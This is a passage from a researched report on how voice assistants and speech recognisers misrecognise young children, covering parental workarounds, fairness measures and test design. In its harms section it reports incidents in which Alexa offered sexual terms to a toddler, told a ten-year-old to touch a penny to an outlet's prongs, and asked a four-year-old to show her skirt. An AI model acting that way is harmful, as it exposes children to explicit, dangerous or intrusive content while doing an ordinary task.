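| Typing for the child | None in the studies of the duck game or the German families | Unknown |
| Giving up | Parents declared the duck game broken; German families dropped failed requests | Children stopped trying in 18 of 107 duck recordings; about 11 abandoned breakdowns per 100 requests in Germany |

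#### An adult voice

An adult can help by repeating a child's exact words if the assistant misrecognized the child's speech, but not if it can't handle the wording. In Kim's study, Alexa responded properly to only about half of the children's requests even when an adult read them aloud and the transcript was perfect. Assistants can also fail to recognize adults' speech, as happened to the mother who asked about the freezer in Lovato's study.

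When a parent's quack also failed in the duck game, the child's pronunciation no longer seemed to be the problem, so parents could stop correcting the child and start to suspect the tablet.

#### A phrase that works

In Mavrina's logs, a boy asked, "Alexa, what can I do together with my mom and sister?" Alexa transcribed the question correctly but did not respond. A woman, presumably his mother, tried "events in" followed by the name of their city and "today", and Alexa said it was not sure how to respond. When she asked what was happening there today, it defined the word "today". Finally, she asked only for events in the city, and Alexa opened a service with recommendations.

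She succeeded because she changed the wording; her adult voice made little difference. She knew that Alexa would need the name of the city and might respond better to keywords than to a natural question. Her version also narrowed her son's request. He had asked what the three of them could do together, which could have meant a board game, but he got a list of public events.

A phrase that works is the only workaround a child can later use alone, but she has to remember the wording and say it clearly enough. In Dangol's study, facilitators told the children the exact phrase for switching off the toys, yet one boy still tried "go to bed" and needed more adult help.

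The logs miss much of this kind of help because Mavrina's team could detect it only when the second person spoke to Alexa. If a mother whispered the right words to her son and he then said them, he would appear in the log to have rephrased the request on his own.

#### Coaching

Parents in the duck study most often told children to try again or showed them how. They praised loud quacks, and a few corrected the child's pronunciation. Most three-year-olds can repeat a word more loudly, but a child who says "wice" for "rice" may not yet be able to produce an "r" on request.

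Parents who coach also treat the child's speech as the cause of the failure. In the duck game, it never was. One child whined "I can't say quack!" about a mini-game that normally accepts almost any noise. With a real assistant, a child's pronunciation often contributes to the error, but parents can't easily tell when.

#### Typing

Typing avoids the recogniser, so it should be the surest way around a recognition error. But the duck game and the Echo Dot have no keyboard, and Alexa's log contains only spoken requests. If a parent gave up on Alexa and typed the question into a phone, Mavrina's data would show an abandoned request. The lack of documented cases is therefore not evidence that parents rarely type instead.

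Most chatbots accept typed as well as spoken requests, so a parent with a phone to hand can easily type the question instead. This workaround involves the child least, because the parent writes the question and may have to read out the answer.

#### Giving up

Giving up can be sensible. Nobody could have repaired the duck game by talking to it, and once a parent had said so, the child could wait for the next game without feeling responsible. But parents can also give up on a request that would have worked if worded differently. When the assistant only replies "I'm not sure", it is hard for them to tell which is the case.

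Abandoned requests seem to affect how families feel about the device. In Mavrina's study, households that abandoned more requests were less satisfied with Alexa at the end, while the number of successful repairs made no detectable difference. The finding is based on only nine households, but a possible explanation is that the effort of a repair may cancel out some of the pleasure of success.

### Independence and talking together

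Voice appeals to children who cannot yet read because it lets them ask for something without an adult. The children in the duck study evidently liked to manage alone. They seldom asked for help, and when a parent stepped in, they often kept quacking between the parent's attempts. In almost half of the recordings, no parent was involved or could be heard in the background. In those cases, a workaround that depends on an adult could have helped only if the child went to find one.

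Failed requests also take up parents' time. In *Parenting with Alexa While the Family is at Home*, an article from the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Beneteau suggests using a smart speaker to read stories, sing songs or tell jokes when a parent needs a break. If the child can't start the story without help, the parent loses part of the break. Helping with one failed request takes only a minute or so, but a child who makes many requests a day could interrupt a parent repeatedly.

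Some of this time is useful, because parents and children talk while they work on the problem. Research cited by Cheng and colleagues suggests that preschoolers learn more from media when they discuss it with a parent, and children learn their first language largely from adults' examples and corrections. Some of the recorded exchanges during the duck game were also cheerful. When the boy shouted "QUACK OUT LOUD!", his father laughed and told him he was smart.

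A smart speaker can also bring a family together when it works. For *Parenting with Alexa*, Beneteau, Boone and colleagues (2020) interviewed ten families before and after four weeks with a smart speaker and recorded how they used it. The speaker caused occasional conflict, but it encouraged communication, changed who in the family had access to technology and supported parents' existing goals. Some parents used the timer to settle arguments over toys, and one child used random numbers to decide when an activity should start. Some families felt that their children listened to Alexa more than to relatives, though Beneteau warns that this may have been because the speaker was new.

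A parent and child can also have such conversations when the assistant works correctly. They can talk about ducks while the right song is playing, and the parent can choose when to join in. The benefit of talking together is therefore a weak argument for tolerating recognition errors, but it is a good reason to design assistants that several people can use at once.

Some newer products make it harder for parents to join in. When University of Cambridge researchers filmed 14 young children with the plush toy Gabbo, the toy sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to be listening. If a parent whispers a better phrase to the child, such a toy may answer the parent instead.

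## What harm does misrecognition do to children?

When an assistant mishears a child, she usually loses a minute or two and doesn't get the song or answer she wanted. Some mistakes do more harm, and people may not notice it at the time. The table separates four kinds of harm and grades the evidence for each.

| Harm | How it happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | The child doesn't get what she asked for and has no other way to ask | Good on how often requests fail, thin on what children then go without |
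| Unsuitable content or unintended actions | The assistant acts on something the child didn't ask for | A few reported incidents, no reliable rate |
| Wrong judgments of reading or speech | Software counts its own error as the child's | Good on how often the software is wrong, very thin on the effect on pupils |
| Lower confidence or misplaced trust | The child blames herself, or believes an answer to a different question | Mostly indirect: studies of adults, and experiments without any mishearing |

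### Loss of access

Studies in homes and schools leave little doubt that young children's requests to voice assistants often fail. Mishearing causes only some of these failures, so even perfect speech recognition would not prevent the rest.

How much a failed request harms a child depends on what else the child can do. For *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids*, Figueiredo (2025) spent seven weeks interviewing and observing Brazilian children aged 9 to 11, along with parents and teachers. When an assistant failed, the children rephrased the command until it worked or switched to YouTube or a homework site. Some recorded the assistant's spoken answers on their phones to replay them. A four-year-old who cannot yet read can try rephrasing, but a homework site is little use to her, and if she searches YouTube by voice, she again depends on speech recognition.

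Researchers have counted failed requests, but they don't seem to have tracked what children did with their questions afterwards. A girl who gets no answer about freezers may ask her father and have a better conversation, or she may forget the question. The research therefore documents the inconvenience well, but the effect of this lost access on learning is unknown.

### Unsuitable content and unintended actions

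The best-known case is a YouTube video from December 2016 in which a toddler asks Alexa to "play Digger, Digger". According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, Alexa couldn't find the song at first. On the third try, it asked whether he wanted "a station for porn" and read out a string of sexual terms while the adults shouted at it to stop. *Boy requests song from Amazon Alexa, but gets porn instead* reports that the video had more than 7 million views within about a week.

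The main facts hold up. Several outlets described the same exchange, and Complex (2016) reports that a company representative told the news site Mashable that the problem had been resolved. Consumerist's *Alexa Has Very Explicit Response To Toddler's Seemingly Innocent Song Request* (2016) raised the possibility that adults had staged it. The company's response makes an outright fake less likely, but adults may still have known what the phrase would produce. The headlines also exaggerated what happened, since the articles describe Alexa offering pornography but not playing any.

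It is less certain that Alexa misheard the boy, because the video records what he and Alexa said but not the recogniser's transcript. Alexa may have misheard "digger" as another word, or it may have transcribed the request correctly and then matched it to a badly labelled item in a music catalogue. Either error could lead to an explicit offer only because the catalogue contained explicit items and no filter blocked them.

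In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a "challenge to do". It told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which can cause electric shocks and fires. Alexa had taken the challenge from an online article that warned against it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous 'challenge' to child* (2021). Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* quotes the reply, which began "Here's something I found on the web" and left out the warning. Amazon then updated Alexa. Alexa had recognised the girl's request for a challenge but chose a dangerous one, so better recognition of children's speech would not have prevented the error.

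In early 2026, a four-year-old in Texas was telling a silly story to Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, when it interrupted and asked to see what she was wearing. She said she was wearing a skirt, and it asked to see that. According to IBTimes UK's *'Let Me Look At Your Skirt'*, Amazon said that Alexa had "misunderstood a request" and tried to start a feature that describes what is in front of the camera. The child's profile blocked the camera, and Amazon changed the reply so that Alexa now just says the feature is unavailable. The case is harder to classify because "misunderstood" could mean that the system got the words wrong or that it took part of a story for a command. The OECD's incident record, *Amazon Alexa Makes Inappropriate Comments to Child, Prompting Parental Outrage* (2026), mentions emotional distress, but the IBTimes account describes only the reaction of the mother, who got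 rid of Alexa.

Unintended purchases are another common worry. Fortune (2017) reported that a six-year-old in Texas had ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her parents' Echo. Nothing in the report suggests that Alexa misheard her. Fortune also said that a television report about the girl had set off orders in viewers' homes, but the fact-checking site Snopes (2017) could not confirm any and pointed out that a buyer would have had to answer "yes" when Alexa asked for confirmation. Mavrina's team found cases in their family logs where Alexa acted on remarks that were not requests, but they didn't analyse these cases.

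More systematic evidence that recognisers can insert offensive words into innocent speech comes from captions. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, collected about 7,000 videos from 24 YouTube Kids channels and compared automatic transcripts from Google and Amazon. In one video about toys, "crab" became "crap". Across the same 1,437 videos from the channel Ryan's World, they counted 383 highly inappropriate words in Amazon's transcripts and 9 in Google's. They used a word list to count, so the totals may include words that someone really said, but they also released 652 clips in which a recogniser had added an offensive word. The gap between the companies suggests that such errors are partly avoidable. A caption won't harm a child who can't read, but an assistant could use the same wrong word to search for a video.

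### Wrong judgments of a child's reading or speech

Reading software typically gives a child a text, transcribes her reading and compares the two. If she reads "duck" correctly but the software transcribes it as "truck", it may record a reading mistake.

Suppose a child reads 100 words and gets 95 right. If the recogniser rejects 11% of the correct words, it adds about 10 false mistakes to her 5 real ones, and her score drops from 95 to about 85. Even if the software catches every real mistake, only about a third of the mistakes on her record are her own. The general formula is:

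share of flagged mistakes that are real = rM / (rM + fC)

M is the number of words she misread, C the number she read correctly, r the share of real mistakes that the software catches and f the share of correct words that it rejects. With r at 100% and f at 11%, the results for three readers are:

| Words read correctly | Real mistakes | False mistakes added | Share of flagged mistakes that are real |
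|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| 95 of 100 | 5 | 10 | 32% |
| 99 of 100 | 1 | 11 | 8% |

The better a child reads, the less likely it is that a mistake flagged by the software is real. The software also narrows the gap between good and poor readers' scores, because it subtracts slightly more from the good readers' scores.

Real systems come close to these numbers. *Reading Miscue Detection in Primary School through Automatic Speech Recognition* (Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on 71 Dutch pupils aged 6 to 13 who read a story aloud at their own level. Of the 11,322 words that people had marked as read correctly, a version of Wav2Vec2 got 10% wrong and Whisper 7%.

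The team then used both recognisers to find reading miscues, such as swapped or skipped words. They didn't count false starts that the child corrected.

| Recogniser | Real miscues found | Flagged miscues that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 83% | 29% |
| Whisper | 53% | 52% |

About seven in ten of the miscues that Wav2Vec2 flagged were false alarms. Whisper raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly half of the real miscues. It often left a misread word out of the transcript, and sometimes replaced it with the correct word. Missed miscues can do harm too, since a child who needs help may get a good score and therefore no help.

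The choice of recogniser could therefore change a teacher's view of a class. When Gao and colleagues counted reading errors of every kind, including false starts, the count from Wav2Vec2 was 1.85 times the number the children had made, and the count from Whisper was 0.58 times that number. Whisper had the lower word error rate, so a recogniser can be better at transcription and still miss more of the errors a reading test is meant to find.

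Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025) later got better results from the same recordings in *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts*. They first gave Whisper an unrelated text full of artificial reading mistakes, which made it more likely to transcribe mistakes instead of correcting them. A language model then compared the story with Whisper's transcript and another from Wav2Vec2. The share of real mistakes found rose from 31% to 70%, and the share of flagged mistakes that were real rose from 54% to 76%, so about one flag in four was still wrong. These figures cover all reading errors, so they aren't directly comparable with the miscue results in the table.

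The pupils were reading texts at a level they had mastered. Beginners are harder to transcribe. In the recordings of Dutch third-graders who were still learning to read, the best recogniser had a word error rate of 70%, so software that relied on it could hardly judge their reading.

Children who can't yet read face a similar risk in speech assessment. If a child says "wice" for "rice" and the recogniser writes "rice", the transcript hides a mispronunciation that the therapist needs to know about. The recogniser can also write "wice" when the child said "rice" correctly, which records a mistake the child didn't make. Broca, the Italian tool for therapists, still made about 16 errors per 100 speech sounds after training on children's recordings.

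These studies measure the software's mistakes but not the effects on pupils. A teacher who listens to the recording can easily correct a false alarm. The risk is greater if a school uses the score to place pupils in reading groups and nobody checks it.

### Self-blame

Many writers assume that repeated failures damage children's confidence. The World Economic Forum's *Voice recognition technology doesn't work for kids* states that telling children they are wrong when they are right "damages their confidence", but offers no data. Holmes (2025), in *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle with Children's Voices*, writes more cautiously that repeated failures "may discourage" children from using learning tools. The preschoolers' behaviour in the duck game doesn't show whether their confidence suffered, because a child who says "quack" again may think either that she said it badly or that the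 tablet wasn't listening.

Studies have measured self-blame directly in adults. Mavrina and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Luger and Sellen in which less experienced users were more likely to blame themselves for breakdowns and so feel bad. They also cite Cho and Rader's finding that people blamed themselves when the assistant gave only a neutral reply, such as "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that yet." In their own study, they asked the adults in the nine families, but not the children, whom they blamed. Adults who didn't blame themselves were more inclined to rephrase a failed request. A four-year-old hears the same neutral replies as an adult, but we can only guess whether she also blames herself.

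Children's remarks suggest that some blame themselves when a device fails, while others blame the device. One child in the duck game whined that he or she couldn't say "quack", which sounds like self-blame. But a girl in Dangol's study concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work," when her toy failed to continue a story. A boy in the same study gave his toy harder and harder sums and cheered when it got stuck. Some children in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) admitted calling their smart speakers "stupid".

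These children may be unusually ready to blame the machine. Those in Dangol's study were 6 to 11 years old and belonged to a design group that regularly evaluates technology with adult researchers. The researchers had asked them what they disliked about the toys, whereas a three-year-old alone with a speaker isn't asked to criticise it. Writing for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, psychologists Girouard and Gelman report that in their privacy research, children often held the user responsible for what happens to information online. Children might also hold the user responsible for a misheard request, but the experiments didn't test that.

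### Trust in the wrong answer

Young children seem to trust voice assistants a great deal, and many have used them at home, which suggests that being misheard does not destroy their trust. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 310 children aged four to six whom they would ask about topics such as rain, electricity and how fish breathe. One group chose between a familiar voice assistant and another child, and the other group chose between an assistant and a teacher. Both groups preferred the assistant, and they also tended to prefer its explanations.

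In the experiment with another child, one explanation was informative and the other was circular (for example, that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land). On the first question, the quality of the explanation did not detectably affect which one the children endorsed. However, an experimenter read out all the answers over a video call, so the children never spoke to an assistant or had it mishear them. The study therefore shows how much trust children start with, but not how that trust changes after a failure.

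A mishearing that produces a plausible answer is more serious when children place high trust in the assistant. Suppose a child asks, "Do bees sleep?" and the recogniser transcribes "bees" as "bears". The assistant answers, "Yes, they sleep through much of the winter." Because the answer doesn't name the animal, the child can't tell from it that the assistant misheard, and may now believe something false about bees.

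Earlier studies that Haber and colleagues review found that three-year-olds would rather learn from an accurate robot than from an inaccurate one. Repeated mishearing might therefore lower children's trust in an assistant, but that would not necessarily harm them, because it could teach them to check strange answers with a parent.

Toys that present themselves as friends raise a different concern. In the University of Cambridge study, a three-year-old told the plush toy Gabbo "I'm sad", and the toy misheard and replied cheerfully. The researchers noted that this may have signalled that the child's sadness was unimportant. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may confide in a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. Her worry is reasonable, but one exchange isn't enough to tell whether the child felt dismissed.

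### Brief failures and slow effects

A good reply to most of these worries is that many failures last only a few seconds and children often take them cheerfully. Children sounded frustrated in fewer than a quarter of the duck-game recordings, and the toddler in the 2016 video didn't seem to register what Alexa had said. People often misunderstand young children too, so a child may not be troubled when a speaker does. The University of Washington's account of the duck game includes a comment that adults don't expect perfect communication when they talk to children.

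This is convincing for the typical failure, but short studies can miss rare harms. Suppose one request in 10,000 leads to an obscene reply. If requests are independent, a study of 900 requests has a 91% chance of recording none. Yet a million children making ten requests a day would get roughly 1,000 obscene replies a day. News reports cover some of these events, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many requests went well or how many bad replies went unreported.

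Slow harms are also hard to detect in studies lasting two or five weeks. A child who gradually stops asking questions leaves fewer failures in the log, so the assistant may appear to be improving. Even short studies are scarce for toys built on language models. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the Cambridge team found only seven earlier studies of AI toys, all published between 2019 and 2022. Goodacre told Spichak that research "really needs to catch up".

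Longer studies alone would not show whether misrecognition makes children less confident, because the children whose speech a recogniser gets wrong most often are probably also the ones people misunderstand most. A shy five-year-old with a high error rate may have become shy because people at nursery misunderstood them. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving some of these children a more accurate recogniser and checking months later whether they speak up more than the others.

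## When is the difference in accuracy unfair, and how should it be measured?

Recognisers make more errors with young children than with older children or adults. This difference is not automatically unfair; that depends on whether developers could have avoided the extra errors and how much those errors harm the children. A difference can be unfair even if it breaks no law.

Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, separate two meanings of "discriminate": telling speakers apart, which is morally neutral, and treating some of them harmfully. They argue that systematic misrecognition is a form of disrespect because it adds to past injustices against people whose speech is already looked down on. This argument applies better to dialects than to age groups, because everyone was once a young child and most four-year-olds will have a lower error rate within a few years,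 as they get older. The case that recognisers treat young children unfairly therefore has to rest mainly on errors that could be avoided and on errors that burden these children more than other users.

### Five measures of one improvement

DrivenData's recogniser pasketti-word has a word error rate (WER) of 31% for ages 3 to 4 and 10% for ages 8 to 11. Suppose an earlier recogniser made twice as many errors with each group, 62% and 20%. The table compares the two recognisers on five measures. The last two use (1 − WER)⁵, a rough estimate of the chance of getting every word of a five-word request right.

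| Measure | Earlier recogniser | pasketti-word |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in error rate (younger minus older) | 42 points | 21 points |
| Ratio of error rates (younger divided by older) | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Error in the worst-served group | 62% | 31% |
| Task success: chance of a perfect five-word request, younger and older | 0.8% and 33% | 16% and 59% |
| Effort: average attempts needed for one, younger and older | 126 and 3 | 6 and 1.7 |

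When both groups' error rates halve, the difference between them also halves and the ratio stays the same. But the gap in task success grows from 32 points to 43, because the share of requests recognised without any error rises more for the older children. Depending on the measure, a company could truthfully report that the gap had halved, or a critic that it had widened. The success figures are rough, but the conflict between the measures does not depend on the exact numbers.

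Counting correct words instead of errors also changes the ratio. If inserted words are ignored, 38% of the younger children's words were recognised and 80% of the older children's, a ratio of 0.48. With pasketti-word, the figures are 69% and 90%, a ratio of 0.77, which looks like clear progress.

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe a measure that many researchers use, the relative error of a group:

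relative error = 100 × (group's WER − everyone's WER) / everyone's WER

Researchers then subtract the lowest relative error from the highest. If the two age groups are the same size, the relative error is +51% for the younger children and −51% for the older children with either recogniser. Like the ratio, this measure does not change when all errors halve.

Improvements in speech recognition rarely reduce errors by the same proportion for younger and older speakers. DrivenData compared its second model, pasketti-phonetic, which transcribes individual speech sounds, with a leading open alternative. For ages 3 to 4, the error rate was 66% with the alternative and 36% with pasketti-phonetic. For ages 12 and over, it was 42% and 16%. The difference between the age groups was therefore smaller with pasketti-phonetic, at 20 points rather than 24, but the ratio between their error rates was higher,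 at 2.3 rather than 1.6.

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an even starker example in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*. They trained the large Whisper model to transcribe conversations between a clinician and a child during autism assessments, and to label who was speaking. Its error rate, which also counts words credited to the wrong speaker, was 35.0% for children and 8.4% for adults, compared with 40.2% and 13.9% for the best conventional system they tested. Both rates fell by about five points, so the difference between children and adults barely changed, but the ratio of the children's rate to the adults' rose from 2.9 to 4.2.

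The new system makes fewer errors with children, so it would be odd to call it less fair to them. A developer could also get a perfect ratio of 1 by making a recogniser worse for adults, which would help nobody. Error in the worst-served group and task success are therefore better main measures. The difference and the ratio are still useful for checking whether one group is getting much less of the benefit.

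### Why equal error rates would not be enough

Suppose an assistant fails on 20 of every 100 requests from a four-year-old, and on 20 of every 100 from her father. Each of them rescues 3 of the 20 by speaking again, which is close to the 15% success rate after a failed request in the German family logs. The father types another 15 into his phone and is left with 2 unmet requests. His daughter cannot type, so she is left with 17. Apart from the 15%, these numbers are invented, but the calculation is general:

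unmet requests = f × (1 − r)

Here f is the share of requests that fail, and r is the share of those failures that the user gets around. The father's r is 90% and his daughter's is 15%. For only 2 in 100 of her requests to go unmet, the assistant would have to fail on about 2.4% of them, less than an eighth of its failure rate for him.

The formula also leaves out failures that look like successes, such as when the assistant answers a question about bees with facts about bears. The father can catch this mistake by reading the transcript, but his daughter can't read yet.

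Parents can close some of this gap by typing or rephrasing for the child, but only when they are nearby. This help also takes up their time and makes the child less independent.

A better objection is that adults' requests often matter more. In Choi and Choi's slides, three people try to refill a parent's blood-pressure prescription by voice. The speaker of standard American English needs 30 seconds, while a speaker who repeats and restarts words needs several attempts and 3 minutes. These times are illustrative, not measured, but a delayed prescription is plainly worse than the wrong duck song. A developer who can fix only one of these problems should fix the prescription request. That priority doesn't make it fair, though, that each failure burdens the child more.

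The argument from lack of alternatives can apply at any age. An eleven-year-old with cerebral palsy may read well and still be unable to use a keyboard. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026), which describes a voice interface for a children's programming language, cites research that up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy have dysarthria (slurred or slow speech), and that this can reduce recognition accuracy to between 50% and 60%. Speech recognition may therefore be least accurate for some of the children who most need it.

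### What a test should count

WER is calculated from a transcript, so it leaves out children whose speech the device never detected. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that WER cannot measure the exclusion of people whose language a system does not support, because there is no output to score. A missed wake word also leaves no output to score. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, make a similar point about endpointing: a speaker whom the system cuts off is at a disadvantage even if the system would have recognised every word.

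Benchmarks can also miss failures on the few words that matter most. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on US street names spoken by people in the United States. On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong, even though such systems have low error rates on standard benchmarks. Song titles and characters' names in children's requests may be misrecognised in a similar way, so a test should include the things children ask for.

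A test for children who cannot yet read should start from everything the child tried to get from the device, including attempts the device did not detect. It should then count at least the following:

| What to count | How to record it | Why WER is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Failed wake words | A separate recorder or an observer | The device produces no transcript |
| Requests cut short | Compare the full recording with the part the device kept | The device may transcribe that part perfectly |
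| Attempts and time per success | Group repeated requests for the same thing | Three tries look like three unrelated recordings |
| Abandoned requests | Note what the child wanted and never got | A child who gives up produces fewer bad recordings |
| Adult help | Note who spoke, typed or suggested words | A parent's clear repetition can lower the average WER |
| Wrong answers the child accepted | Ask the child afterwards what she found out | A harmless error and a misleading one count the same |

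Suppose a four-year-old asks a smart speaker for 100 things in a week. The speaker does not wake for 20 of her first attempts and fails on 30 of the other 80. Of these 50 failed requests, she gets 5 to work by trying again, a parent gets 20 to work, and she gives up on 25. She succeeds on her own 55% of the time, and 75% of the time when a parent's help is included. A test should report both figures to show that the child got what she wanted in those 20 cases, but only with a parent's help.

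Some parents step in sooner than others, so how much help a child gets depends on the household as well as the recogniser. Researchers could control for this by giving each family two recognisers in random order and comparing the results within each family.

Accuracy scores also miss the effort some adults put into using speech recognition. *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, a dissertation from the University of Washington, surveyed speakers from four US dialect communities, who described changing their dialect, exaggerating their pronunciation and managing their emotions to get a recogniser to work. Some blamed themselves even though they knew the systems excluded speakers like them, and some stopped using the technology. A low error rate among such speakers could partly reflect how hard they work to be understood.

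Someone also has to decide how to weigh a minute of a parent's time against a child's ability to manage alone. Families can judge this better than engineers, but researchers seldom ask the people affected. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research on bias in speech technology, reports that machine-learning papers often reduce fairness to equal performance. It found none that let the affected community define fairness or lead the audit.

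### Is young children's speech hard for everyone?

If people also struggle to understand young children, some of the extra errors may be nobody's fault. Researchers can check this by giving people and recognisers the same recordings.

In her bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, Huisman (2026) compared adults' transcripts of children's speech with those of two speech recognisers. She chose 40 sentences of at least five words from Dutch children aged 7 to 11 who were talking to a machine. Twenty adults, half of them parents or caretakers, heard each sentence once through headphones and typed what they heard.

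| Listener or recogniser | WER |
|---|---|
| Parents and caretakers | 18.0% |
| Other adults | 17.2% |
| Google Telephony | 12.8% |
| A research model trained on Dutch adults | 18.5% |

None of the differences she tested was statistically significant. For these children, the objection holds up fairly well, because people missed about one word in six and the recognisers did no worse. People left out more words than the recognisers did, perhaps because they wrote nothing when they were unsure, while a recogniser usually outputs a word anyway.

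The result does not prove that people and recognisers are equally good, because 40 sentences are too few to rule out a modest difference. Huisman also excluded clips in which background noise obscured the speech and would have made the task harder. People can also achieve a lower error rate than her listeners' 17.6% average. Trained transcribers produced the reference transcripts, and a second transcriber checked them. In a small pilot, one person's WER fell from 20.4% to 13.7% when they could play each clip up to three times, though having already heard the sentences may explain some of the improvement.

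The biggest limitation is that the recordings include nobody under seven. The comparison of Siri and human listeners, which included younger children, points the other way, since people did better than Siri at every age tested, from two and a half upwards. So the objection is strongest for school-age children and weakest for the children who depend on voice most. DrivenData's chart of error rates shows professional transcribers at 8 to 10%, and much higher rates for recognisers with children under six. But the human figure comes from OpenAI's work on Whisper and does not describe people transcribing young children, so the gap between the two does not measure avoidable error.

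Another check is whether a recogniser improves after training on children's speech. If it improves greatly, the earlier errors were not inherent in the recordings. *BabAR* (2026) describes a system that transcribes the speech sounds of young children in everyday recordings. Two existing systems made more than 120 errors per 100 sounds, while BabAR, which was trained on this kind of speech, made about 42. Much of the gain came from adding fewer sounds that the child had not made. These additions fell from about 60 per 100 sounds to 5 as the system learned to ignore other voices and noise. It is unclear how many of the remaining errors are avoidable. Comparable systems make fewer than 10 errors per 100 sounds on adults, but those adults are reading aloud in quiet conditions.

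An avoidable error isn't always a sign of neglect. Shrivastava, Speights and Pathak, in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, point out that labelled recordings of children, particularly those with speech disorders, are hard and costly to collect and raise ethical problems. A developer who tried and failed to get such recordings is less to blame than one who never checked how the product works for children.

Leaving children out of test data is harder to excuse than leaving them out of training data, because testing needs far fewer recordings. Fair-speech, a collection made to test recognisers for fairness, contains smart-speaker commands from 593 people, none of them children. Herron and colleagues note that protecting children's identities takes care, which may explain the omission, but a product can pass this test and still fail with children, a large group of its users. Testing of the Bambara reading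 app from Mali had a similar gap. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* reports that the app's recogniser did worst with readers under ten, yet everyone in the classroom trials was ten or older.

### Which children does a recogniser serve worst?

An average for "children" can hide differences among children as large as those between children and adults. One example comes from the autism assessments that Xu and colleagues studied. The test group came from one hospital, and many of the children who were not autistic had other diagnoses, such as ADHD or a language disorder. Clinicians had scored the severity of each child's autism-related behaviour from 1 to 10. The table shows the error rates of the retrained Whisper model.

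| Age | Low severity (1–3) | High severity (6–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or younger | 33.3% | 42.0% |
| Older than 8 | 32.8% | 38.8% |

Severity made a difference of 6 to 9 points, and age at most 3. The high-severity groups were small, with 22 and 20 sessions. The children's average age was about eight and a half, so the table provides little evidence about preschoolers. In separate recordings of typically developing children aged 3 to 5 playing or telling stories, the error rate was 48.4% for the children and 19.8% for the adults with them. The younger children's error rate was higher than that of the high-severity groups, but their recordings were also noisier.

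For speech disorders more generally, there is clear evidence of a problem but little agreement on its size. *Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* tested Whisper, Wav2Vec2 and a third type of system on children with conditions including dysarthria, stuttering and hearing loss, and all three made substantial errors. To illustrate what such an error could mean, Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a child who says "My chest hurts" and a computer that transcribes this as "My test works."

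Home language can matter more than age. *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, 2026) tested 12 recognisers, including current ones from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the recordings from the Netherlands, all 12 did significantly worse with children who were non-native speakers of Dutch than with native-speaking children. The largest gap between native and non-native speakers was 41.4 percentage points, compared with 16.1 for age and 11.7 for gender, though the largest gap may come from the adults in the study. Nobody had recorded how well the non-native children knew Dutch, so the effects of accent can't be separated from those of still learning the language.

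The study also shows why a test should combine categories. Among native Dutch speakers, every recogniser did worse with children than with teenagers. Among non-native speakers, 11 of the 12 did about equally well with children and adults. A comparison by age alone or by home language alone would miss this difference.

The evidence on dialect is weaker for children than for adults. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which five commercial recognisers transcribed white Americans' speech more accurately than Black Americans'. All three models that Herron and colleagues tested on the smart-speaker commands in Fair-speech also did worst with Black native speakers of English. For children, The Learning Agency cites a 2022 study with a WER of about 19% for speakers of African American or Southern English aged 6 to 10. The same summary gives 18% and 21% for that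 age group in two other studies, so these figures do not show a dialect gap. To measure one, researchers would have to test children of the same age with different dialects on the same task.

DrivenData's published descriptions of its two pasketti models break down the results by age, speech pathology, race, sex, and the setting and source of the recordings. This is good practice, but separate breakdowns can still hide poor results for children who belong to two badly served groups, such as four-year-olds who stutter and speak another language at home.

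Testing such combinations takes many children. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging each speaker's results first, so that one talkative child does not dominate the group. They estimate that a test needs about 35 speakers in each group to reliably detect a 10-point difference in WER, if speakers within a group typically vary by 15 points. Dividing children by three age bands, two language backgrounds, and whether they have a speech disorder gives 12 groups, which would require 420 children. If young children vary by 25 points instead of 15, the same formula gives nearly 100 per group. Recording more speech from the same few children cannot make up for having too few of them. The test that gave Parakeet's error rate for three- and four-year-olds included only 13 children.

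Herron and colleagues also suggest leaving out speakers with extremely high error rates, because a few can distort the average of a small group. In their own analysis, they dropped speakers more than three standard deviations from the mean. That may be reasonable for adults with a faulty microphone, but with preschoolers it could remove the children the assistant misunderstands most often. Testers should keep these children in and report how many there are.

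## Can training on children's speech close the gap, and may the recordings be collected?

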